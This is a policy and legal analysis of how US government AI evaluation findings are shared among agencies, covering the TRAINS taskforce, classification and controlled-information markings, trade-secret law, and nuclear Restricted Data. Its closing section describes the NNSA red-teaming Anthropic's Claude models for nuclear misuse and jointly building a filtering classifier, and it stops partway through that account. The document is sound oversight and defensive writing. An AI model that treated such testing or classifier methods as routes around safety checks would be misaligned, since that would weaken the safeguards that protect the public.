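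Those requests have still met resistance. Protect Democracy sued, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. But around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This dispute is only a rough guide to what would happen if somebody requested the developer agreements from NIST. NIST would have a stronger case that the documents contain companies' trade secrets, but it would struggle to argue that every line does.

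### The TRAINS Taskforce

AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024, with itself as chair. The first members were:

- Defense, with the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- Energy, with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, with CISA
- Health and Human Services, through the NIH.

The Energy Department's copy of NIST's announcement lists the laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Some design nuclear weapons, while others are better known for biology, energy or computing.

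Members were to develop new tests and benchmarks together, assess national security risks jointly and run red-team exercises. Each would contribute its expertise, equipment and other resources. The list of subjects was close to the hazards in NSM-25, but it added critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities and did not mention autonomy by name. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported that members would help to evaluate models according to their expertise, so an NSA specialist would presumably work on hacking tests and have little to do with pathogen tests.

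NIST's slides from March 2026 described CAISI as a "central hub" for testing within the government. They said one goal of the TRAINS taskforce was to pass findings to "key partners" among the government's national security agencies, which could use them in their own work. Distributing findings had not been among the taskforce's stated jobs in 2024. The slides are the clearest official statement that the institute's findings are supposed to reach other agencies.

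The handover is still a goal. NIST did not identify any finding that the taskforce had distributed, and it did not name the key partners. These partners may not include every taskforce member, since one member, the NIH, is mainly a research agency. They may also include intelligence agencies that don't belong to the taskforce.

#### Who belongs to it now

The count of more than ten agencies comes from a note that NIST added to its 2024 announcement on May 4, 2026, the day before CAISI announced its new agreements. NIST wrote that TRAINS had "continued to expand".

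The figure is hard to match with the agencies named. The slides from late March list CAISI, Homeland Security (with CISA), Energy, Defense, the NSA and the NIH as current members, all of which belonged from the start. Even if each department and named office counts separately, and the Defense Department's AI office is still a member, the total is only eight. Either several agencies joined without NIST naming them, or NIST counted some of the laboratories, which people don't normally call agencies. The phrase "continued to expand" suggests that new members joined. Treasury is an obvious candidate because of its growing role in cybersecurity, but that is a guess.

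Very few of the individuals' names are public either. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory named its two representatives a month after the taskforce's launch (PNNL, 2024). Jessica Baweja is an applied research psychologist who leads work on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja said the taskforce offered AI safety experts an opportunity "to conduct evaluations of AI models before they are deployed".

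Neither representative is described as a weapons specialist, and a laboratory probably needs people in that role who understand how to test AI. But if the institute asked them about an unusual chemical, they would presumably have to ask a colleague who is a chemist. That chemist, whom the institute might not know, would then also see the finding.

#### Its authority and its record

The taskforce does not appear to have a published charter, so there is no public rule on who can join, how members handle what they learn or whether they must answer a request. AISI presented TRAINS as putting NSM-25 into practice, and Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. The rescission may not have changed much, because the March slides had already placed TRAINS under a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan, and officials don't need a presidential memorandum to hold a meeting. But an invitation would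 not be enough to make the NSA share a result or lend a specialist.

When the TRAINS taskforce began, Defense One reported uncertainty about whether AISI would survive Trump's return to office, but the taskforce was still growing eighteen months later.

The taskforce's condition since June 2026 is much harder to judge, because no later public document appears to describe it at work. The institute's careers page refers to "close partnerships across the federal government, including the national security community", which is encouraging but general. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale that helps agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The taskforce was meant to develop benchmarks like this, but a private company's benchmark does not show that taskforce members were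 involved.

TRAINS does not appear to have published any results in its own name. The sensitivity of much of its subject could explain this, but the institute has also had less freedom to publish. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed claims from people familiar with the matter that the administration had told the institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the taskforce is active.

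The institute has no permanent director, which is a reason for some pessimism about the taskforce it chairs. If busy specialists at other agencies stopped attending, it is unclear who would make them come back.

### Three forms of handover

NIST's descriptions use words such as "participate", "feedback" and "distribute" without explaining what a member of the taskforce actually receives. Suppose that a developer gives the institute an unreleased model that seems unusually good at chemistry, and the institute wants help from a chemist at Homeland Security. It could proceed in at least three ways:

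- **A visiting evaluator.** The chemist joins the institute's testers, questions the model directly and sees its full answers.
- **A written result.** The institute runs the test and sends Homeland Security a report, with the scores and perhaps some of the answers.
- **Advice without the raw material.** The chemist suggests questions that would distinguish a dangerous model from a good textbook. The institute asks them and keeps the answers.

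A visit gives one chemist a detailed understanding of the model, but Homeland Security may not get a document. A written report can reach everyone there who needs it and remains available after the chemist changes jobs. But it is easier to copy, forward or steal, and the institute can attach conditions to it but can't supervise every reader.

Asking an outside chemist for advice reveals the least about a developer's findings, but if the institute asks whether a particular reaction would work, the chemist may guess that a model proposed it. The chemist may also give worse advice without seeing the model's answers. A model might describe a reaction correctly but leave out the step that makes it practical, and the institute's staff might not notice.

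The public evidence differs for each.

| Form | Best public evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting evaluator | NIST's May 2026 announcement that evaluators from across government may take part, and Baweja's description at PNNL | The agreements very probably allow it, and it has probably happened. Nobody has published an example. |
| Written result | The goal of distributing findings in NIST's March 2026 slides | The institute intends to do it. There is no public example, format or list of recipients. |
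| Advice without the raw material | NIST's May 2026 reference to regular feedback through TRAINS, and the taskforce's work on new tests | Members give feedback regularly. Whether they do so without seeing models or results is not public. |

The evidence is strongest for visits. NIST mentioned them in the same announcement as the agreements, and a laboratory's representative understood them to be part of the job. NIST described only advice as regular, but the same sentence covers evaluators who take part in the tests, so some of the people giving feedback may have seen the model. A member who helps write a benchmark needs no access to any company's model.

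There is less evidence that the institute shares written results than there is for other kinds of handover, although written results are probably what most people imagine when they hear that a finding "goes to" the NSA. It would be surprising if the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations and never sent a result to another agency, especially after making distribution a goal. But an official could not learn from NIST's publications whether Homeland Security holds a report on a particular model.

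One form of handover can also lead to another. A visiting chemist from Homeland Security may later write a memo for a supervisor, as officials generally do after a useful meeting. The department would then have a written result that the institute had not written, checked or perhaps even seen. If the agreements have a rule about such memos, it is not public.

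## Deciding who may see a finding

Suppose the visiting chemist from Homeland Security writes a memo about the model, and an analyst at the Defense Department asks for a copy. Nobody has published a need-to-know rule for AI findings, so the chemist has to apply the general rules for federal information. If the memo is classified, the chemist may share it only if the analyst needs it for authorized work. If it is controlled but unclassified, sharing it only has to further an authorized government purpose. Other laws protect any company secrets in the memo, but they restrict publication much more than sharing between agencies.

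The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the rules for both classified and controlled information. Judging by the titles, only one of the notices it had posted by early November 2026 is about AI. That notice, from March, prohibits agency staff from entering either kind of information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other unapproved environments (ISOO, 2026). The chemist therefore can't have a public chatbot summarize the memo, but the notice does not cover who else may read it. Agencies may have unpublished rules. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also has a nondisclosure clause for its cyber process.

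### Classified findings

The main rules on classified information are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed. Under section 4.1, a person may see classified information if three conditions hold:

1. An agency head, or someone the agency head has chosen for the task, has found the person eligible. This is the clearance.
2. The person has signed an approved nondisclosure agreement.
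3. The person has a need to know the information.

The text that ISOO publishes defines the third condition, need-to-know, as a determination "within the executive branch" that someone requires "access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function. An analyst who follows AI in general might find the chemist's memo useful but would not require it, and so would not meet the condition. An analyst whose job is to prepare troops for new chemical threats probably would. The words "assist in" allow contractors to qualify too.

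The order does not name the official who makes this determination. An official briefing pamphlet, hosted by The Black Vault, a private archive of government documents, gives the job to whoever holds the information. The holder has to confirm the other person's identity, clearance and need-to-know. So the chemist, not the analyst's supervisor, would decide whether the analyst gets the memo.

Holders have more reason to refuse access than to grant it. The penalties for negligent disclosure include suspension without pay and removal. Section 4.2 requires agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who qualify, but an unjustified refusal is much harder to notice than a leak. The chemist may also know very little about the analyst's job and have to rely on the analyst's account of it.

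An older order, the White House's *Access to Classified Information*, likewise requires every employee, however senior, to have both eligibility and a need to know. Under Executive Order 13526, agencies must also establish that someone needs access before they start the clearance procedure. That could slow the institute down, because its main job is unclassified testing and some of its specialists may never have needed a clearance.

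In an emergency, an agency head can disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it in order to respond to an imminent threat to life or defend the country. For example, the agency head could tell a hospital director without a clearance about an expected attack. The disclosing agency has to share as little information as possible with as few people as possible, and promptly notify the agency that the information came from.

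When information is under exceptional threat, an agency can also make access stricter than usual by creating a special access program. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only the heads of State, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice, the Director of National Intelligence, and their principal deputies can create one. The Commerce Secretary is not on the list, so if the institute wanted such a program for its most dangerous findings, it would have to persuade another department to run it. Restricted Data has separate rules under the Atomic Energy Act.

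#### Passing on another agency's information

Suppose the memo repeats classified information from the NSA. Under section 4.1(i), the chemist can still send it to another agency without asking the NSA, as long as the recipient meets the three conditions and the NSA hasn't marked the information as needing its permission first. For documents from before the order took effect in 2010, the default was that an agency had to ask before passing them on.

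Two details of this rule widen the possible audience. The Defense Department counts as one agency, so one part of it can send a report to another without passing it to a new agency. Separate directives apply to intelligence sources and methods. The rule also covers "U.S. entities", which include state governments, public health bodies and private companies that are part of the country's critical infrastructure. An engineer with a security clearance at a power company could therefore receive a classified finding about attacks on the grid.

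The power to require permission is called originator control. Intelligence agencies mark material subject to it ORCON, and a recipient needs the originating agency's permission before sharing it further. They mark information PROPIN if a company supplied it expecting the government to protect it. Under the traditional intelligence rules, an agency needs permission from both the originating agency and the company before it releases PROPIN material outside the federal government. Contractors count as outside, even if they work in a government office.

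PROPIN in this sense would give an AI developer a say in who reads its findings, but there is no public sign that the institute uses it this way. Only agencies can use ordinary originator control. A developer can print "do not forward" on every page of a report, but the words have no effect under the order because the developer is not an "originating agency". Any veto developers have over onward distribution is probably in their unpublished agreements with the institute.

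#### Whether the order is still in force

No published order appears to have amended or replaced these access rules by December 2026. In its March notice on AI, ISOO told agencies to follow the 2009 order. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from September, describes the classification system as still governed almost entirely by executive order. But in March 2025 President Trump told agencies to look for classification policies stricter than necessary and report within 45 days, and those reports could lead to a new order.

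### Controlled unclassified findings

The institute leads unclassified evaluations, so the rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) probably apply to more of its findings than the classification rules do. The CUI rules are in 32 CFR Part 2002 (eCFR, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, 2016). Before the CUI program, agencies each marked and handled sensitive information in their own way, which made it harder to share.

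A finding counts as controlled unclassified information (CUI) only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control that type of information. Danger alone is not enough, and agencies may not invent controls without such a basis. Trade secrets qualify, so a developer's confidential test report is fairly easy to protect. The government's own test of a model that anyone can download is harder to protect, because it may not contain any company's secrets. If officials found something alarming in such a test, they would need another legal basis for controlling it, or would have to consider whether they could classify it.

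The definition also excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and did not get from the government. A test report can therefore be CUI at the institute even though these rules do not stop the developer from publishing its own copy.

Agencies should share CUI when the sharing meets four conditions:

- It is consistent with the law or policy that made the information CUI.
- It furthers a lawful government purpose.
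- No authorized marking restricts it.
- No other law prohibits it.

A lawful government purpose is "any activity, mission, function, operation, or endeavor" within the legal authority of the federal government or of bodies such as state and local police. This standard is very easy to meet. The analyst who follows AI in general could not have had the classified memo but could probably have an unclassified one, since reading it would further the Defense Department's authorized work. The word "should" also means that the chemist needs a reason to withhold the unclassified memo, rather than a reason to share it as with the classified one.

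The person sending CUI must reasonably expect that every intended recipient has a lawful purpose, but federal employees do not need a background investigation or signed agreement to receive it. The four conditions hardly limit how many officials can read a finding in practice, so an agency that wants a small audience has to use a marking.

#### Markings that narrow distribution

The National Archives' *Limited Dissemination Controls* lists the markings that agencies can use to restrict CUI. These are the ones that matter most for AI findings:

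| Marking | Who may receive the information | Likely effect on an AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| FED ONLY | Executive branch employees and the armed forces | Excludes the contractor staff of national laboratories |
| FEDCON | The same people, plus contractors who need it for their contracts | Includes the laboratories |
| NOCON | Anyone with a lawful purpose except contractors | Excludes the laboratories but includes state and local officials |
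| DL ONLY | Only the people or organizations on an attached list | Lets the institute choose each reader |
| NOFORN | No foreign governments, organizations or citizens | Excludes the British institute and foreign scientists working in the US |
| REL TO | The named countries or international organizations only | Could allow the British institute to have a copy |

Marking a sensitive finding FED ONLY would often be a mistake. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so an official who added FED ONLY to a finding about pathogens could shut out the scientists the institute had recruited to assess it.

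Of the dissemination markings, DL ONLY comes closest to need-to-know, because the agency chooses each recipient. It overrides the others but not restrictions in a law or regulation.

Only the agency that designated the information as CUI can apply these markings. If the institute sends Homeland Security a report without one, Homeland Security has to ask the institute before adding FED ONLY. Under the rules, an official who has consulted the agency's policy and still seriously doubts that a marking is appropriate should leave it off. Agencies also may not label information CUI to spare anyone embarrassment, so they cannot control information about a safeguard failure just because it would make the developer look careless.

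The marking goes in a banner at the top of the page. ISOO (2021) explained in a training class that the banner starts with "CUI" or "CONTROLLED", followed by a double slash and the category, and then any dissemination marking. The category for general proprietary business information is also abbreviated PROPIN, so a company's confidential test results might carry the banner "CUI//PROPIN//FED ONLY". A developer who saw PROPIN on a document could easily misunderstand it, because the word traditionally gives the company a veto in intelligence reports but only identifies the type of information in a CUI banner.

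The first page must also identify the agency that designated the information. Where feasible, it should give a date or event after which the controls end. The event must be one that any reader can verify, such as a model's public launch.

An agency can waive the CUI rules in an emergency. In September 2026, ISOO (2026) listed "a critical need to immediately share information" among the possible reasons, but expected such waivers only in "extremely rare cases". The agency still has to tell recipients that the information is controlled and submit the waiver to ISOO within 30 days.

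#### Contractors

A contractor must meet the same three conditions as an official to see classified information, and can face sanctions for mishandling it. For CUI, more depends on the contract. An agency should, whenever feasible, have a written agreement with any outside organization that receives CUI. The agreement must require the organization to follow the CUI rules and report any failure to comply, and must warn it about the penalties for misuse.

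ISOO (2026) repeated and expanded on these duties in guidance on September 2. It said agencies must tell a main contractor which information is CUI, who may have access to it, and how to mark, protect and eventually dispose of it. A standard clause for nearly all federal contracts involving CUI was still a proposal in August. Under the version the National Law Review described, contractors would have to safeguard only the CUI listed on a form, and there would be a procedure for information the agency had missed or marked wrongly.

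When an agency's mission requires it to share CUI with an organization that has not signed an agreement, the agency must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" it to protect the information. This could be a problem if a scientist at a national laboratory calls a university biologist for a second opinion. It is probably not a problem at the laboratories themselves, which have long-standing contracts with the Energy Department.

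### Protections for company information

If only the CUI rules applied, thousands of officials could read a report, so developers have good reason to care about the laws on business secrets. But those laws limit the number of readers inside the government much less than a developer might hope.

#### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business data "to any extent not authorized by law". A convicted employee loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The statute has no explicit exception for telling another agency, so, read literally, it could apply to an institute tester who emails a developer's results to the NSA.

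Government lawyers have mostly rejected that reading. The Department of Justice's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) concluded that the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could give their confidential data to other financial regulators. It cited a federal appeals court that in 1979 had "seriously" doubted whether the act was meant to stop transfers between agencies at all. It also relied on a broader principle from a 1985 opinion, that agencies may share information for official purposes unless Congress has unmistakably prohibited it by law.

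The 1999 opinion left open whether the act ever applies between agencies, because the regulator's own statute authorized the sharing. A cautious lawyer at the Commerce Department would therefore look for a statute that authorizes the institute to share.

In a 1981 opinion, *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, the Department of Justice concluded that Commerce could give companies' confidential export data to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. For most of the data, the department relied on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which allows one agency to share information it has collected with another. Staff at the receiving agency then face the same penalties for leaking the information as the staff who collected it.

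But that act covers only information from identical questions or requirements put to ten or more people or companies. The institute has announced agreements with five developers and may well ask each for different things, so it would probably need some other authority, such as NIST's general statutory role in AI standards. The 1999 lawyers accepted that such authority can be implied. That would give the institute a good argument, though apparently no one has tested it in public.

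An agency does not always have the authority to share protected information with another agency. In a 1980 opinion, listed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The OLC's Opinions*, the Justice Department found that the highway safety agency had no authority to give protected business information to the Federal Trade Commission in the circumstances it considered. That opinion is older than the other two and probably carries less weight.

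The act is written for federal officers and employees, and it is less clear whether it covers contractors. When Congress wanted it to cover consultants to the mortgage regulator, it added words about people acting on the regulator's behalf, which suggests that the act did not clearly cover them before. A scientist employed by the company that runs a national laboratory may therefore be bound mainly by the laboratory's contract and a nondisclosure agreement, rather than by the threat of prison under the act. However, other criminal laws prohibit anyone with a clearance from disclosing classified information.

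#### Freedom of Information Act exemptions

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets members of the public request government records. Every agency that holds a copy of a report may receive a request for it and must be able to justify withholding it. FOIA does not affect whether the institute can send the report to Homeland Security.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that information can be confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (McCarthy, Wolff and Sterling, 2019) reported that the Justice Department's guidance did not then require an assurance at the time of submission.

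A developer's own test report fits this exemption well. The institute's evaluation of the same model fits less well because the government produced it rather than obtaining it from the company, though the parts that would reveal the company's secrets should still qualify. Exemption 1 protects classified information. Outside law enforcement records, no exemption covers information simply because it is dangerous.

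Labelling a report CUI does not protect it from a FOIA request. Under the CUI rules, agencies must decide such requests based on the document's content and the FOIA exemptions, regardless of its marking.

#### Cooperative research agreements

A federal laboratory can also work with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. The CRADA law prohibits disclosure of the trade secrets and confidential business information that the company brings to the work. It also allows the government to protect results of the joint work for up to five years, including from FOIA requests, if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them.

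This second protection would be valuable to a developer because it can cover results that government testers helped to produce, which Exemption 4 protects least. It is not public whether any of the developers working with the institute has a CRADA.

The CRADA law does not mention sharing between agencies. Under the reasoning of the 1985 opinion, a general ban on disclosure is probably not clear enough to stop one agency from giving information to another for official use. A developer that wanted to keep its results away from the NSA or the export-control bureau would do better to write that restriction into the agreement.

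### An invented example

In a fictional case, a developer gives the institute a 40-page confidential report on an unreleased model's abilities in biology. The report describes a harmless practice experiment and contains the test questions, the model's full answers, the scores, and the developer's interpretation. The institute designates the report CUI because it contains trade secrets, then prepares two shorter versions.

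| Version | New readers | Total readers | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report, 40 pages | 4 institute testers, 2 biologists at Homeland Security, 3 scientists at a national laboratory | 9 | CUI//PROPIN//DL ONLY, with a list of nine names |
| Results summary, 3 pages, with scores but no questions or answers | 18 officials planning the government's response | 27 | CUI//PROPIN//FEDCON |
| Conclusion, one paragraph | 120 managers and emergency planners in several agencies | 147 | CUI, until the model's public launch |

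All 147 people must have a lawful government purpose, and an emergency planner could arguably show one for reading all 40 pages, since planning for disease outbreaks is an authorized activity and more detail might help. Only the list attached to the full report keeps the planner from reading it. The institute can defend the restriction because the planner can do the job without the model's answers, while the nine people on the list have to check whether those answers are correct.

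The summary is marked FEDCON so that the three laboratory scientists can read it. If it had been marked FED ONLY, they could have read the report but not its summary.

The paragraph might say that the model helps beginners noticeably more than earlier models did, and that the developer will add safeguards before a launch in March. It contains no scientific detail, but the model's existence and launch date are confidential business information, so the paragraph is CUI for now. The institute can name the launch as the event that ends the controls. After that, there may be no legal basis for restricting the paragraph, even if officials would prefer to.

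Preparing three versions takes some effort, but it greatly reduces the number of people who see the model's answers. If the institute had sent everyone the full report, 147 people would have had those answers instead of nine.

#### If the report is classified

The developer's own report would normally stay unclassified because it is the company's private information. Suppose instead that government testers wrote the 40 pages using intelligence about who might want biological weapons, and that an authorized official classified the report as Secret.

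Each reader must now have a clearance, a nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Two of the institute's testers and one of the laboratory scientists have no clearance, which leaves six readers for the full report. The summary repeats Secret results, so it is also Secret. Of the 18 officials who would have received it, seven have no clearance, and three others have one but don't need the scores to do their jobs. The other eight receive it, so 14 people in total see the report or the summary.

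Who may read the paragraph depends on what it contains. A classified conclusion stays classified when a writer shortens or restates it. If the conclusion is Secret, perhaps only 30 of the 120 managers and planners would qualify to read it, for a total of 44 readers. If only the intelligence about possible attackers is classified, the institute can leave that out and send an unclassified paragraph to all 147.

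| Version | Readers if unclassified | Readers if Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 9 | 6 |
| Results summary | 27 | 14 |
| Conclusion | 147 | 44, or 147 with the classified part left out |

Classification may also exclude the developer. If nobody at the company has a clearance, the people best able to fix the model cannot read the government's description of the problem. The institute could give them an unclassified description, but it would take care to write one that is useful and contains nothing Secret.

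If Homeland Security supplied the intelligence and marked it as needing permission to share, the institute would have to ask Homeland Security before sending the report to the Energy Department. Without that marking, the institute would only have to check that the recipients met the three conditions.

### How many people should know

The best evidence for limiting who sees a finding comes from leaks by people who had clearances. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables, most of which had nothing to do with her work. Defense Daily reported that Obama then ordered agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats and tighten control of classified networks. In 2023 the authorities arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician who had posted secret intelligence reports in an online chat group. Teixeira had a clearance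 because he maintained the computer systems, but he had no need to know what was in the reports.

A leaked AI finding could do damage for longer than many other leaks. If it reveals how to get dangerous answers out of a model whose weights are public, officials can't undo the leak the way they can change a compromised password. Developers also share findings voluntarily, and one that learned that people across six departments knew about its unreleased model might send less next time, leaving the government without findings it would otherwise have had.

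A disaster at least as serious, the September 11 attacks, supports the case for wide distribution. The CIA had learned by March 2000 that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but officials did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001. The discovery of such failures made better sharing between agencies a national priority, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Administration Identifies Unclassified Information to be Safeguarded*, and the CUI program was partly a result.

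There is also a lot of evidence that officials restrict too much. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 new decisions to classify information and 49 million decisions to mark material as classified because it repeated or was based on classified information. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data was poor, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Even if they are several times too high, it is hard to believe that all of that material needed protection.

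Trump's March 2025 order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which also required the review of classification policies, directs agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records so that they can find waste, fraud and abuse. An official investigating the institute's spending could conceivably use the order to request a CUI finding, but one who was merely curious about AI could not. POGO, a government watchdog group, has criticized the order for weakening protections on personal data. A developer could raise a similar objection about trade secrets.

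Manning and Teixeira could open large numbers of complete documents they didn't need, whereas before September 11, the people who could have acted on a single fact didn't know it existed. A planner who is told only that a new model helps beginners with biology can start preparing, but can't leak the model's answers. This is a strong argument for sharing conclusions widely and limiting the full answers to a few specialists, as in the invented example.

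The approach depends heavily on who writes the summary. Suppose all nine readers of the full report are biologists, and one of the model's answers would have worried a customs inspector. The biologists might leave that answer out of the summary because it was scientifically trivial, and an inspector who had read only the summary would have no reason to ask for the other 37 pages.

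## Nuclear findings and the national laboratories

A developer can bring the institute a finding about nuclear weapons, but the institute's unclassified testers can do little with it. A correct answer about weapon design may be Restricted Data, which is secret by statute no matter who produces it. The Department of Energy controls who may hold such data, so the department has to lead, mostly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the laboratories that design the weapons.

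### Why a model's answer can be secret

Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, excludes anything the government has declassified, which is why a student can read how a power reactor works. It probably also excludes much of what a tester might ask about a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

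Lawyers call such information "born secret", because it is secret without an official having to classify it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains the doctrine through a 1979 case. The writer Howard Morland had used interviews and public material to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing his article. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before. A federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine.

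Language models are very good at combining scattered public facts, which is what worried the judge about Morland. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be Restricted Data, even if every fact in them came from a public website. They add that the weights of a publicly downloadable model might themselves be "born secret" if users can retrieve the information from them. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret.

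The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine in writing whether information that private persons generated without a government contract is Restricted Data. They cannot delegate this decision, but Energy's Director of Classification can decide for other nuclear information. The decision therefore arguably belongs to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary if a developer's employee gets a worrying answer from the company's own model, and probably to the Director if an NNSA scientist gets the same answer in a government test. It is unclear how the rule, which Energy wrote in 2018, applies to text that a company's software wrote for a government employee.

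The same regulations prohibit people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, since a comment can do more damage than the original. A model's private answer isn't open literature, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a tester at the institute gets ten pages about weapon design from a model and emails them to a physicist at Los Alamos. The tester may have sent Restricted Data over an unclassified network. If the physicist replies that page six is right and the rest is wrong, the reply is more useful to a bomb-maker than the ten pages were. Even a test score can reveal something to a reader who also has the questions and answers.

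The Energy Department may also have a subpoena power that the institute lacks. Zhang and Henderson argue that if the Energy Secretary suspected that a model was disclosing nuclear secrets, the Secretary could subpoena its developer in order to evaluate the model's outputs. Nearly every other route for findings to reach the government depends on the developer's consent.

### Who may hold nuclear weapon data

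The Atomic Energy Act adds its own test to the ordinary rules for classified information. Someone must investigate a person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Department of Energy, which inherited this job from the Atomic Energy Commission, must determine that giving the person access will not endanger the country. The department can accept another agency's investigation if that agency granted a clearance based on it. A separate section of the U.S. Code allows Defense Department staff, contractors and members of the armed forces to receive Restricted Data that they need for their duties if the head of their agency or a designee certifies the need.

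*Control of Nuclear Weapon Data*, a Department of Energy order dated August 5, 2026, gives the detailed rules for weapons information. It replaced a 2011 order. The department's own clearances are Q and L, and Q is the higher. People with another agency's clearance also need a briefing on Restricted Data, called a "read-in", and a further briefing to see the most sensitive design information.

| Clearance | Secret Restricted Data | Secret weapon design information | Top Secret Restricted Data |
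|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Q | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy L | No | No | No |
| Top Secret, with read-in and design briefing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top Secret, with read-in only | Yes | No | Yes, except design information |
| Secret, with read-in | Yes | No | No |

Someone with a Top Secret clearance who has not been read in cannot see even Confidential Restricted Data. An institute tester who had qualified to read a Secret report on biological weapons might therefore be unable to read a nuclear one.

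Everyone in the table must also have a need to know to see nuclear weapon data, and some of that data belongs to categories called Sigmas, which have an extra need-to-know requirement. Of the three active Sigmas, Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 concern the devices that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, and Department of Energy (2026) rules require a separate authorization for data in those two categories. Sigma 20 concerns improvised nuclear devices, which terrorists might build. It is the most obvious category for a finding that a model helps amateurs build one, and the director of Energy's Office of Nuclear Threat Science makes the final decision on whether information belongs in it.

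The August order also abolished Sigma 18, the access category for information that would help another country build a weapon based on a proven American design. A finding that a model could give a foreign government such help would still be nuclear weapon data, but it would have no additional access category unless it fell under another Sigma.

Onward distribution is slower than for other secrets, which agencies can normally pass on without asking. Before a contractor-run laboratory sends out nuclear weapon data, its security officials must check the classification and markings, and then confirm that the recipient has:

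- the right clearance
- a need to know
- authorization for any Sigma category involved
- a registered facility where the data can be stored.

If the recipient works for Defense or another agency outside Energy, the laboratory must also confirm the person's clearance through an NNSA coordinator. Sigma data may not be sent over SIPRNet, the Defense Department's main network for Secret information. Foreign nationals can have access only under formal agreements between governments, so the institute could not bring in its British counterpart as easily as it did for OpenAI's products.

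AI companies also can't easily get access to Restricted Data. The Department of Energy issues permits that let private firms see some of it for civil uses such as uranium enrichment, but the permits exclude information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons. A developer that wanted to check its model's answers against real weapon designs would need cleared staff and a different arrangement with the department.

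### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

The fullest public account of where a nuclear finding goes concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, four months before the institute signed its first agreements with developers and six months before Biden's memorandum gave Energy its nuclear testing role. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA started by red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. A pilot program running to February 2025 let the NNSA test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well.

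Anthropic believed the NNSA's use of Claude was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company. The NNSA could then ask the model classified questions without typing them into a commercial website.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Claude ever gave the NNSA a dangerous answer.

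#### Building a filter without passing on secrets

After about a year of testing, the two sides moved from measuring the risk to reducing it. They worked with Energy's national laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that separates concerning conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier on August 21.

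The NNSA knew what a dangerous conversation looked like but could not reveal the classified reasons. Anthropic had real conversations but had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic called this gap the hardest part of the project, harder than the engineering. They got around it in four steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.
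2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It also used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign.
3. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results.
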